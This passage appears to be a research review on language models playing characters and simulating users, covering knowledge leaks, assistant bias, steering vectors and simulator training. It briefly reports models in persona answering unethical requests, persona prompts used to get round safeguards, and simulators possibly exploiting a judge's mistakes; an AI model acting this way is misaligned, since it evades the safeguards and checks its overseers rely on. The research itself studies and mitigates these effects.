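Early work focused on general knowledge. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play*, Sadeq, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether characters used knowledge from other stories or from later in their own. Anakin Skywalker of *Star Wars* described Spock, from *Star Trek*, as a wise mentor. Harry Potter, on his first evening at school, saw guilt and remorse in a teacher's glance and referred to the man's "final actions", which happen years later.

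Their remedy, RoleFact, has the model draft an answer using relevant scenes from the script, then splits the draft into individual facts. A fact stays if the scenes support it. If they don't, RoleFact asks the model several times whether the story supports the fact, and keeps it if at least 60% of the answers are yes. The model then rewrites the draft without the rejected facts.

With GPT-3.5, RoleFact raised the share of supported facts in answers to trick questions from 0.61 to 0.72. In answers about particular scenes, it reduced the number of facts the character should not yet know from 26.5 to 14.7 per hundred answers. More than half of these errors remained, perhaps because its second check covers the whole story, so a true fact about the ending can pass.

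Suppressing the model's own knowledge altogether gave worse results, because a model needs to know a good deal about a character like Harry Potter to play him. When the researchers anonymised the prompts so that the model couldn't easily recognise the story, RoleFact's share of supported facts fell to 0.56.

### Recognising a limit and keeping to it

A character might use knowledge it should not have because the model misjudges what the character knows, or because the model judges correctly and answers anyway. *CHARM* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these explanations using 40 real and fictional characters from five cultural regions. Some questions involved things from outside the character's time, such as what Shakespeare does when his smartphone battery dies. Others were about someone outside the character's world, such as Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy in a modern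 television drama.

The researchers tested awareness and behaviour in separate conversations. In one, they asked a model playing Shakespeare whether he knew Beth Harmon. In the other, they asked who taught her chess and gave five options, including the true answer (an orphanage custodian) and "I cannot answer that question". The last two columns show how often a model recognised a limit to its character's knowledge in the first conversation but answered the question in the second.

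| Model | Recognised the limit | Declined to answer | Recognised but answered, time | Recognised but answered, other world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 45% | 5% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94% | 64% | 7% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 38% | 41% | 61% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88% | 41% | 18% | 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 60% | 18% | 30% |

When the six models answered questions that their character should not have been able to answer, each had more often recognised this limit than missed it. GPT-4o recognised the limit and answered anyway in 72% of cases overall, and missed it and answered in 9%.

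GPT-5.5 usually avoided using knowledge from after a character's time but rarely avoided using knowledge from outside the character's world. The test's wording may explain some of this difference. The prompt asked for the answer the character would give, but it also told the model to "select the correct answer". That instruction may have led the model to give the factually correct answer when there was one, as there is for a question about Beth Harmon's teacher but not for one about Shakespeare's phone.

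Han and colleagues conclude that models often fail to suppress facts they have learned. To check this, they asked the same questions again with the model playing the person concerned, such as Beth Harmon. GPT-5.5 had recognised the limit but still chosen the true answer 519 times, and it chose that answer again in 510 of those cases. The explanation fits GPT-4o less well. After recognising the limit, it still answered about 570 questions about other worlds but chose the true answer only 60 times, so most of its errors were wrong answers rather than leaked facts.

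The failures occurred in about half of cases or more for English-speaking and Spanish characters, compared with under 40% for Korean and Indonesian ones. Han and colleagues suggest that facts a model has learned well are harder to suppress, but the regional differences varied a lot between models.

GPT-4o did considerably better when it was first asked about the limits of its character's knowledge. When Shakespeare had just said that he didn't know Beth Harmon, the model declined the next question about her much more often. Across all questions about other worlds, its rate of declining rose from 10.4% to 80.6%. Han and colleagues caution that the model may simply have been staying consistent with its previous answer. Asking first would still be useful in practice, though a developer would have to anticipate which limits a conversation will test.

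### The glove in the church

The prompt is the second source of knowledge a character should not have. Games and simulated societies keep a record of who is present, what was said and who could hear it, and often give the whole record to the model playing one character. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether the model then uses only the parts its character could know. The "curse of knowledge" is psychologists' term for the difficulty people have in setting aside what they know when they think about someone who knows less.

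In one scene, Qwen3.5-9B plays Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented coastal town. Alex says, "The glove is in the church." The record includes this sentence but marks it as inaudible to Mira. A companion then asks her what she has learned about the item and its location. Mira replies, "I heard Alex mention the glove is in the church," and adds that he wasn't speaking to her directly.

A lucky guess is unlikely here, but it would be a problem in a scene with an obvious hiding place. Each of the study's 480 scenes therefore has a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In Mira's twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell, and Mira now reports a broom in the stairwell. Zhang's measure is

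net use = 100 × average of (T − F),

where T is 1 if the reply names the object or place from its own scene, F is 1 if it names the object or place from the twin, and each is otherwise 0. If Mira guessed the church every time, she would score +1 in the first scene and −1 in the twin, which average to 0. Her actual replies score 1 in both, so net use is 100 percentage points.

In a separate call, Zhang gave the same model the same record and asked whether Mira had heard Alex. The model answered no in both versions.

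### Eleven models that knew better

Mira's case was typical of the eleven open-weight models in the study, which had at most 40 billion parameters. Net use was 67 points for speech in a language the character didn't know and 72 points for speech the character couldn't hear. No model scored below 45 points on either. When Zhang replaced the speech with meaningless noise, characters named the hidden object or place in only 0.3% of replies.

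Ten of the eleven models correctly judged from the record, at least 87% of the time, whether the character understood the foreign speech, and nine were as accurate about whether the character heard it. Even in scenes where the model had answered correctly about understanding, net use was 68 points. Sometimes the character denied understanding the speech and revealed part of its content in the same reply: "I can't understand a word they're saying. Something about the parking lot, though."

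Characters used knowledge they should not have had even when the companion's question didn't ask for it. Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the others had said, 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when asked what to do next.

In another set of scenes, characters also revealed private messages (72 points) and actions they couldn't see (61 points). Hidden facts also affected what characters did. When characters played by four of the models had to choose one of two places to search, changing the hidden fact to point to a place raised the share who went there by 49 to 63 points. In a simulation of how rumours travel, a character could therefore act on news that hasn't reached it.

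A plausible cause of these leaks is that models continue a scene as a novelist would, drawing on information the characters lack. Novelists often translate foreign speech for the reader and report what the characters missed. When Zhang told the models to write the character's line as the scene's author, they leaked almost as much as when they played the character. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Letting the models reason before answering made little difference for most of them.

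### Strong models and fragile limits

Some current models can do the task. Five of the six proprietary models scored 9 points or less in every main test, and three of those, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7, never exceeded 1 point. They still used what the character was allowed to know in about 99% of replies, so their low scores didn't come just from refusing to talk. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 26 points for foreign speech, but this fell to 3 when Zhang raised its reasoning effort. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, scored 71 and 78, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

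Good behaviour in one prompt format didn't always carry over to another. Gemma-4-31B rose from 0 to 62 points when only the layout of the record changed, and Qwen3.8-27B rose from 9 to 68 when only the character description changed. With both changes plus a new system prompt and a reworded question, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. A developer therefore needs to test a character in the format the simulation will use.

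### Leaving the secret out

Zhang compared several remedies on six open-weight models. The figures here are averages over hearing, language, sight and private messages.

| What the model works from | Net use of hidden facts | Use of permitted facts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole record | 48 points | 89% |
| The whole record and a written rule about access | 31 points | 96% |
| Its own summary of what the character perceives | 19 points | 73% |
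| Only what the character observes | 0 points | 87% |

Only the last method stopped the leak. A program replaces each hidden event with whatever the character could still notice, such as "Alex appears to put something away." A model can't reveal a sentence it never received, so this result is expected. The more useful finding is that the characters kept almost all of their permitted knowledge, whereas models that filtered the record themselves often discarded it along with the secrets.

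This remedy depends on accurate records of who perceived what. Such records were easy to keep for Zhang's scenes, which were short and contained one hidden fact each, but they take more work in a long story. In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled thousands of facts from eight novels with the characters who could know them, and let each character retrieve only the facts labelled for it. Inspector Lestrade, for example, shouldn't confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made while Lestrade was elsewhere.

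Characters with a memory that restricted who could retrieve which facts declined 81% of questions beyond their knowledge, compared with 10% for characters that used ordinary retrieval from the whole book. They also answered slightly more of the questions they should have been able to answer (68% against 64%). Without the restriction, they declined only 50% of questions beyond their knowledge. Some of the remaining errors may come from information about a famous novel in the model's training data, which a filter on retrieved facts can't remove.

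### One author for both sides

In some simulations, one model writes every character's lines. In *Is this the real life?*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared this method with two others, using characters who each had a private goal. In the script version, one model was given both characters' goals and secrets and wrote the whole conversation. In the agent version, a separate model call produced each character's turns using only that character's information. A third version kept the agents separate but gave each one the other's goals and secrets.

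GPT-4 scored the characters from 0 to 10 on how well they achieved their goals. With GPT-3.5, the script version scored 8.44, the agents who could read each other's minds 7.45, and the ordinary agents 6.95. Human raters also found the scripts more natural than the ordinary agents' wordy conversations.

The scripts succeeded partly because the scriptwriter used knowledge that the characters did not have. In one task, two strangers at a party each have a list of friends and must find out whether they have one in common. A scriptwriter that can see both lists has one stranger ask almost at once, "do you know Jacob?", and Jacob is the mutual friend. On average, the shared name came up 13% of the way through the scripts and 39% of the way through the agents' conversations. In bargaining tasks, 94% of scripts ended in a deal, compared with 30% of the agents' negotiations.

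A model trained on scripts picks up these habits without the knowledge behind them. After Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on scripts, its agents sounded as natural as the scripts and reached deals 93% of the time, but they barely improved at finding mutual friends. One agent confidently opened by naming a friend the other person didn't have.

These models are old, and the experiment didn't include conversations between people, so 30% may not be the right rate of agreement either. But a simulator that wrote both sides of a negotiation would give a researcher little evidence of how two people with private information would behave. Researchers don't always disclose their method. Zhou and colleagues had to read Smallville's code to find out how its characters conversed, and found that an early version had used something close to the script method.

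### Treasure in an empty field

Separate agents with private information can still make errors by inventing facts. Builders often want agents to invent some details, such as an age missing from a persona, but an invented feature of the shared world can mislead everyone in it.

In *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024) placed ten agents on an empty 50-by-50 grid. The agents ran on a small Llama 2 model and started with no personality or memories. At each of 100 steps, they sent messages to any agents within five squares, updated a written memory and chose whether to move.

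By step 4, an agent was recommending a nearby cave system. At step 10, agent 0 proposed looking for a hidden treasure, and at step 16 it described trees arranged "almost like a map". None of these existed. Talk of the cave and a hill spread within one cluster of agents, and talk of the treasure and the trees within another. Agent 0's memory recorded empty space and no particular goal after step 1, but by step 100 it described an alliance of ten agents to find the treasure.

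The clustering suggests that agents picked up the inventions from their neighbours, although agents that share a model might also invent the same things independently. When the researchers let messages travel farther, the total number of hallucinations rose. Takata and colleagues suggest that the inventions helped keep conversations varied. But agents pursuing an imaginary treasure are no longer responding to the experiment's environment, which is a problem for a researcher studying how people explore unfamiliar ground.

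*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes how such a claim can gain credibility. One agent's statement enters another's prompt, and the second agent treats it as evidence and repeats it. The repetition then looks like independent support. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how persistent the result can be in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, though with planted falsehoods instead of spontaneous ones. They had some agents promote 540 false claims, from the plausible to the impossible, through messages and articles that the others could search. Acceptance among the other agents reached 96% in the worst case.

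Acceptance of the false claims barely fell after the promoters stopped, because the articles and the agents' memories remained. Countermeasures reduced acceptance from 84% to as little as 28%. Corrections of specific claims worked better than general warnings, but no countermeasure eliminated the false beliefs.

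## Why do simulated people sound like AI assistants?

The most likely explanation is that developers train chat models to play one character, a helpful assistant, and that a prompt to play someone else modifies this character without fully replacing it. Experiments on models' internal activity support this explanation, but they provide less evidence about which part of the training is responsible.

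### One character out of many

A base model learns from text by a vast number of people, so it can continue a conversation in the manner of almost any of them. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe this as a mixture of speakers. If c is the conversation so far, u is the next utterance and z is the speaker's state (personality, mood, beliefs and goals), then

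p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

In effect, the model picks a plausible speaker and writes what that speaker would say. Kang and colleagues argue that after instruction tuning, the speaker's personality is nearly always the assistant's, so it hardly depends on the conversation. Marks and colleagues proposed a similar idea, the persona selection model, in 2026. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, a base model learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them.

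Kang and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned versions of the same models to isolate the effect of that later training. In one task, a traveller has a private list of ten preferences, including outdoor seating because of Covid. The other speaker opens with "Hi, how are you doing today?" The real traveller replied, "Great, I'm alright! Thanks." The base model wrote, "I am doing great. Thanks." The instruction-tuned model wrote that it was in town for the day and wanted Covid-friendly places with outdoor seating.

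Instruction-tuned simulators stated an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and about 1 for base models. The count somewhat exaggerates the difference because instruction-tuned models copied the wording of the preference list, which was easier for the annotating model to spot than the paraphrases base models tended to use.

Kang and colleagues also combined the two. A base model wrote several candidate replies, and an instruction-tuned model could only choose among them. The chosen replies were almost as close to human messages as the base model's own. The assistant's manner therefore seems to appear when the instruction-tuned model writes the replies.

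Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a related effect outside conversation. They collected the responses of 208,021 people in psychology experiments and measured how much probability different models gave to each response. Base models predicted the responses better than their further-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference for instruction-tuned models was small (0.11 standard deviations), but within the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

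Reduced randomness alone doesn't explain why models become less human-like after further training, because their single most likely answer also matched people's answers less often than before. The problem is what developers usually train models to do, since further training doesn't have to make them less human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on people's responses in such experiments, became better at predicting responses in new ones.

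### The assistant inside the role

In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the assistant inside a small model, Gemma-3-4B, while it played a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for every character. Another, tied to Gemma's identity as a language model, was active in 11 to 68% of samples, depending on the character.

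When the model wrote a story instead, nearly all of these features were inactive. So the model can write about a character without activating the assistant's features, but they stay active when it speaks to a user as that character. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the role-played characters had to answer an emotional message from a user and the story characters did not. The role-play prompts were also as short as "You are" followed by a name or job, and a more detailed persona might suppress more of the assistant's features.

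### A direction for the user

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to that list, such as raising the first number a lot and lowering the second a little. To find the direction for a trait, researchers average the activations for text with the trait and subtract the average for text without it. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes, without changing the weights or the prompt. If the writing then shows more of the trait, the direction influences the trait rather than only correlating with it.

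Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, used this method to find a direction for the user role in the activations of Qwen 3.5 9B. They took 720 real chatbot conversations, 30 from each of 24 categories such as programming and translation. The model wrote one paragraph reflecting on each conversation as the user and another as the assistant. Both paragraphs were about the same conversation, so subtracting one set of activations from the other should cancel out the topic and leave the role. The researchers repeated this with three wordings of the instruction, and a second model discarded reflections that didn't fit the assigned role.

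If h(d, user) and h(d, assistant) are a layer's activations at the first token of the two reflections on conversation d, the user role vector for that layer is

v = (1/|D|) Σ (h(d, user) − h(d, assistant)), summed over all conversations d in the set D.

To steer the model, the researchers replaced the activations h at every token with

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and α sets the strength. Suppose there were only two activations, averaging (2, 5) for the user reflections and (2, 1) for the assistant ones. Then v is (0, 4), and dividing by its length gives (0, 1). Activations of (3, 4) have length 5, so steering with α = 0.2 adds 1 to the second number and gives (3, 5).

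In the first test, the model wrote a request to an assistant for each of 100 goals, such as assembling flat-pack furniture. The prompt didn't tell it to play a user. An LLM judge scored the requests from 1 to 5 for brevity, informality and information pacing, which is high when the writer holds details back. These are the results for steering at layer 11:

| Steering | Brevity | Informality | Pacing | Average |
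|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the user (α = 0.3) | 3.52 | 3.66 | 4.12 | 3.76 |
| None | 1.66 | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.51 |
| Towards the assistant (α = 0.3) | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

When the model was steered towards the user, it wrote two short sentences requesting help with the furniture. Steering it the other way produced three long sentences about checking the hardware against the diagram and using the pre-drilled holes.

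Thirty people rated a separate sample of 200 requests, and the average score rose from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 at α = 0.3. The gain in informality is less certain than it appears in the table, because the LLM judge's score for it rose only from 1.02 to 1.50 in this sample. The steered requests also copied more of the task description. About 30% of their wording repeated the goal in the same order at α = 0.1, and 63% did at α = 0.3. Real users tend to put things in their own words, so some of the added brevity came with less realistic wording.

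### Users who leave and students who struggle

Jeong and colleagues also tested whether steering makes simulated users more willing to give up. They used 735 real conversations, each eight turns long. After every assistant reply, the model predicted whether the user would continue or stop.

Steering at α = 0.3 raised the share of conversations in which the model predicted an early exit from 48% to 67%. But its predictions matched the turn at which the real user stopped in at most 5.9% of cases (at α = 0.2), compared with 4.4% without steering. Steering also made the model worse at distinguishing conversations that ended after a failure by the assistant from those that ended normally. Without steering, it predicted an exit in 52% of the failed conversations and 27% of the normal ones, a gap of 25 points. Strong steering raised both figures, to 69% and 56%, and narrowed the gap to about 13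 points.

In another test, the model played a confused student talking to a maths tutor. The table shows how often the student's messages contained each of four behaviours.

| Behaviour | Real students | No steering | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 57.2% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Mistake | 9.7% | 12.7% | 24.7% |
| Question | 37.1% | 75.1% | 73.2% |

Jeong and colleagues report that steering exaggerated the behaviours by an average of 17.9 percentage points relative to real students. The table gives almost the same figure if the shortfall in misunderstandings counts as negative. By the same calculation, the unsteered model was already about 7 points too high, so steering added only about 11. Steering made doubts and mistakes less realistic but misunderstandings more realistic. It hardly changed the excess of questions, which accounts for half of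 the total.

Steering could also blur the differences between individuals. Without a description of the particular student, it raised the simulated conversations' similarity to the real ones from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5. When the prompt described the student's writing style, steering lowered the similarity from 3.49 to 3.20. This makes sense if the vector represents users in general, since adding it to every simulated student pushes them all towards the same character. A detailed description is much more effective than steering, as a full profile and the right message length brought similarity to 3.50 without steering.

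### What steering says about the cause

These experiments show that a direction inside the model can make its writing more like a user's or more like an assistant's. It is still unclear whether ordinary simulated users sound like assistants because their activations lie too far towards the assistant's end. Some evidence for this comes from unsteered conversations, where stronger activation along the user direction correlated with greater similarity to real students (0.43, or 0.31 after allowing for message length). But a direction that only made messages shorter might have raised many of the same scores.

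They also don't show that training for helpfulness created the direction, because Jeong and colleagues didn't look for it in a base model. Kang and colleagues' comparison of matched models is better evidence on that point.

The vector also depends on how the model portrays users. One reflection the model wrote in the user's role begins "Reflecting on this exchange, I realize", which few people would write after asking a chatbot for a graduation message. A vector built from such text may capture a stereotype of users along with their real habits, which could explain why strong steering produces caricature.

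### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues located the assistant among many other characters. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and answer 240 questions in each role under five prompts. After a judge removed responses that weren't in character, they averaged the activations for each role. The models also answered the questions as themselves.

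The researchers then looked for the line along which the roles differed most. In all three models it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as reviewers and consultants, with the default assistant almost at the consultants' end. They defined the Assistant Axis more simply as

a = (average activations of the default assistant) − (average activations of the role-played characters).

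The axis affects how fully a model takes on a role. When Qwen 3 32B was told to act as a debugger and asked its name, it said, "My name is Qwen." When steered away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Steered further, it prayed to "the god of the code". So moving away from the assistant helps only up to a point, after which the model sounds theatrical rather than like an ordinary person.

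The axis seems to build on something models learn before assistant training. Adding it to base models made them complete "My job is to" more often with descriptions of helping professions, such as therapist or consultant. This fits the idea that developers shape the assistant from helpful human characters that the base model could already play.

Lu and colleagues ran conversations between assistants and simulated users on coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI to find out what moves a model along the axis. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the assistant's next reply fell on the axis. Practical questions, well-defined tasks and requests for edits kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away.

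The researchers could limit this movement by capping the activations. With a scaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h − a · min(⟨h, a⟩ − τ, 0),

where ⟨h, a⟩ is the current position along the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 2 and the position is 0.5, the rule adds 1.5 along the axis. If the position is already above 2, nothing changes. Applied to a group of middle-to-late layers, the cap reduced harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get round a model's safeguards by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

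This cap would keep a simulated person close to the assistant character it is supposed to leave behind, so a simulated person needs the opposite. Replacing min with max in the formula would instead set an upper limit on how close the model can come to the assistant. Lu and colleagues mention this version but didn't test it on simulated people.

### Two drifts in opposite directions

Simulated people tend to become more like assistants as a conversation goes on, while assistants can become less like themselves. This difference is partly due to where they start. A default assistant starts at the assistant end of the axis, so it has little room to move except away from that end, while a model playing someone else starts further out and can move either way.

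The rest depends on what the conversation is about. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Qwen played an information broker who helps people trade on inside knowledge. Questions about the broker's background moved Qwen further from its assistant persona, and requests for explanations moved it back. After enough explanations, it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests. By then the conversation resembled the kind an assistant usually has, and Qwen was acting like an assistant again. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' characters fit this pattern, since they faded faster when users made ordinary requests. The same pattern would apply to a simulated customer who spends twenty turns discussing bookings and refunds.

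The account has gaps. Lu and colleagues' axis separates the assistant from characters of every kind, while Jeong and colleagues' vector separates it from users, so a model could move away from the assistant without becoming more like a user. The account also doesn't explain why some coding assistants drifted strongly in Ding and colleagues' sessions. Across 23 models, neither a model's family nor its level of reasoning was enough to predict how far it would drift.

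### Ratings, missing practice and attention

Agreeableness may come from the human ratings that developers use in training. If people prefer responses that agree with them, a model trained on their choices will learn to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier evidence that some kinds of excessive agreement grow stronger after training on human preferences.

However, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) found only a weak preference for agreement in three large collections of ratings. In the collection with the largest gap, raters preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. The gaps were often largest where the user deserved agreement. But when users of one open platform made unjustified moral or interpersonal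 claims, the gap was 23.4 points.

Automated judges can also make models too agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than a model trained with instructions that played those values down, though the researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. These results come from assistants, not simulated customers or patients, but they make ratings a plausible source of simulated people's excessive agreement. A more likely source of their long, tidy messages is the preference for polished, structured responses that *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes in training data. Both preferences are better seen as possible causes of the assistant's character than as alternatives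 to assistant bias.

A more distinct cause is that chat models get little training in writing the user's side of a conversation. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested how well models stay in the user's role. A simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question 61% of the time. GPT-4o mini, a weaker assistant, did so 20% of the time. UserLM-8b, which Naous and colleagues trained on real users' messages, did so 6% of the time.

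They also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. Given a summary of what the user wanted, an eight-billion-parameter Llama base model scored 48.1 on real users' messages, its instruction-tuned version scored 21.4 and UserLM-8b scored 4.3. The first two scores seem to contradict the claim that instruction tuning makes models worse at imitating users. One possible reason is that the test's format didn't suit the base model. Kang and colleagues presented conversations to base models as ordinary text and got much better results.

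The large improvement from training suggests that the models sound like assistants partly because they lack practice as users. That doesn't seem to be the only cause, because Naous and colleagues got better simulators by starting from a base model than from an instruction-tuned one. If lack of practice were the only cause, instruction tuning shouldn't have made the simulators worse.

Li and colleagues proposed fading attention to the persona as a cause of drift. This could make the assistant's manner more noticeable later in a conversation, but it can't explain why the traveller answered "how are you doing today?" with a request for outdoor seating, because that was the first thing the traveller said.

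## Can training make simulated people hard to tell from real ones?

Training can make simulated people hard for human judges to tell from real ones, at least in short chats and customer-service conversations. Language models used as judges are usually better at telling them apart. The training target also matters, because a simulator can write convincing sentences and still make decisions that real users wouldn't, or give everyone the same convincing answer.

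### Practice at being the user

Simulated people may sound like assistants partly because chat models get little training in writing users' messages. One remedy is to train a model on the user's side of real conversations. Naous and colleagues trained UserLM this way, using about 90% of a set of 384,336 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. The model learned to write each user message from the conversation up to that point, and to produce a special marker after the assistant's last message to show that the user had left.

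Each training example included a short statement of what the user wanted, which GPT-4o wrote after reading the whole conversation. Without one, a researcher can't direct the simulated user to a particular task. But if the statement contains every detail, the model repeats it. Naous and colleagues therefore limited each statement to a general goal and left the details and wording to the model.

The table compares UserLM with two assistants prompted to play users. Their prompts already included instructions to keep messages short, spread information over several turns and make occasional typos.

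| Measure | Real users | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across first messages | 94.0% | 94.6% | 74.4% | 66.1% |
| Words copied from the stated goal | 1.7% | 2.7% | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1 score, out of 100) | – | 63.5 | 1.4 | 15.3 |
| Likelihood of human authorship, according to the AI-text detector Pangram | 90.2% | 80.2% | 3.3% | 0.04% |
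| Refusing to be diverted from the original question | – | 94.7% | 71.0% | 88.7% |

The results of Naous and colleagues support the claim that a stronger assistant isn't reliably a better simulated user, which is weaker than their own conclusion that better assistants make worse simulators. They used six measures, the five in the table and the test of whether a simulated user tries to answer its own question. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini on three and worse on the other three. Llama models with eight billion and one billion parameters also split the measures evenly, although two of the larger model's wins were tiny. The paper's text reports fewer wins for the larger models than its table shows.

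GPT-4o's losses fit assistant bias. It almost never ended a conversation, and it often went along when the assistant suggested a different topic. An assistant should adapt when a conversation changes direction, but a user has a purpose and should be somewhat stubborn about it. Increasing model size helped more after training on users' messages, and UserLM-8b beat its one-billion-parameter version on all six measures.

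When UserLM played the user, GPT-4o solved 57.4% of a set of maths and programming tasks, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but they did not compare it with results from human users on these tasks. UserLM also communicated only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for the two GPT models, and it often added requirements of its own, such as a particular function name. The simulator may therefore have caused some of the assistant's failures.

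### Passing for a particular user

Training a simulator to copy a real reply treats that reply as the only correct one, although the same person could have said many other things. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a simulator to write replies that could pass for the user's. Their method, Turing-RL, starts with an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. The prompt contains some of the user's earlier messages and a persona that another model summarised from them.

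After fine-tuning on real replies, the simulator writes four candidate replies at each point in a conversation. A much larger Qwen model acts as the judge. It reads the user's earlier messages and compares each candidate with the reply the user really wrote, without knowing which is which. Its score s runs from 1, when the real reply seems much more likely to be the user's, to 7, when the candidate does. A score of 4 means that the judge has no preference. The reward is

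r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

A score of 4 earns (4 − 1)/6, or 0.5, and a score of 5 earns 4/6, or about 0.67. The formula caps scores at 5, so a score of 7 also earns about 0.67 instead of 1.

The algorithm makes a candidate more probable if it earns more than the average of its group of four. Without a cap, the simulator would learn to exaggerate whatever the judge considers human, and its replies would start to look more human than real people's. Wang and colleagues saw this happen in early trials. With the cap, a candidate that scores 7 has no advantage over one that scores 5. But a 5 still earns more than a 4, the score a perfect imitation should get on average, so the cap only limits the exaggeration.

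### Fifty per cent or more?

Wang and colleagues also trained the fine-tuned simulator with a reward for similar content, based on a judge's score of how well each reply covered the points in the real one. They then recruited 360 people on Prolific, showed them a user's earlier messages and two replies, and asked which reply the user had written. Each figure in the table is the share of 600 judgements in which people chose the simulator's reply, with a margin of error of 5 to 6 percentage points.

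| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Fine-tuning and reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning and Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

In chat, people could not tell the simulator from real users even before reinforcement learning. After Turing-RL, they took the simulator for the real user more than half the time. Like GPT-4.5 with its persona, the simulator became more persuasive but no harder to distinguish from real users. On Reddit, reinforcement learning did make the simulator more convincing, but rewarding similar content worked about as well as Turing-RL.

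Ratings from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in the training, supported Turing-RL more clearly. Sonnet rated Turing-RL's replies the most human-like in both settings and found little improvement from the reward for similar content. On 50 users from each setting, it usually identified the real reply more often than a majority vote of about six people did, except with Turing-RL in chat, where the two did about equally well. Sonnet's ratings therefore deserve some weight, but it may make the same mistakes as the judge used in training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator may learn to exploit such mistakes instead of becoming more human-like.

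Turing-RL's replies were about as close in content to the real ones as those of the simulator trained for similarity. By contrast, Pagan and colleagues found that making replies harder to detect moved them further from what the person had said. But neither simulator's replies were very close to the real ones. Versions of Turing-RL scored only 4.7% for similarity in chat and 3.3% on Reddit, so a reply that passed for the user's usually differed from it in content.

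### From single replies to whole conversations

A simulated customer can write a series of believable messages and still buy something the real customer would have refused. *TRACER* describes a simulator trained to avoid this by following the course of real conversations between customers and merchants' service agents. A conversation counts as a conversion if the customer provides contact details, such as a phone number.

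Claude 4.5 Sonnet first labelled every customer message with a level of intent from 0 to 5. At level 0 the customer has left, at 1 they reject the offer, at 3 they ask a simple question, and at 5 they provide contact details. The simulator, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, was fine-tuned to write an intent level along with each message. It was then trained further in complete conversations with an automated agent. Half of the reward depended on whether the conversation ended at the same intent level as the real one, 30% on whether it reached that level in a similar way, and 20% on correct formatting.

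People reach the same decision at different speeds, so comparing conversations turn by turn would be misleading. Suppose a real customer's intent levels are 3, 4, 5 and the simulated customer's are 3, 3, 4, 5. The simulated customer only hesitated for one turn, but every level from the second turn on is out of step. TRACER therefore uses dynamic time warping, a method from speech recognition. It can match one turn with several neighbouring turns in the other conversation, as long as the order stays the same, and it finds the matching with the smallest total difference, D. Here it matches both simulated 3s with the real 3, so D is 0.

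If the real customer took T turns and the simulated one T*, this part of the reward is

exp(−(D + |T* − T|) / T).

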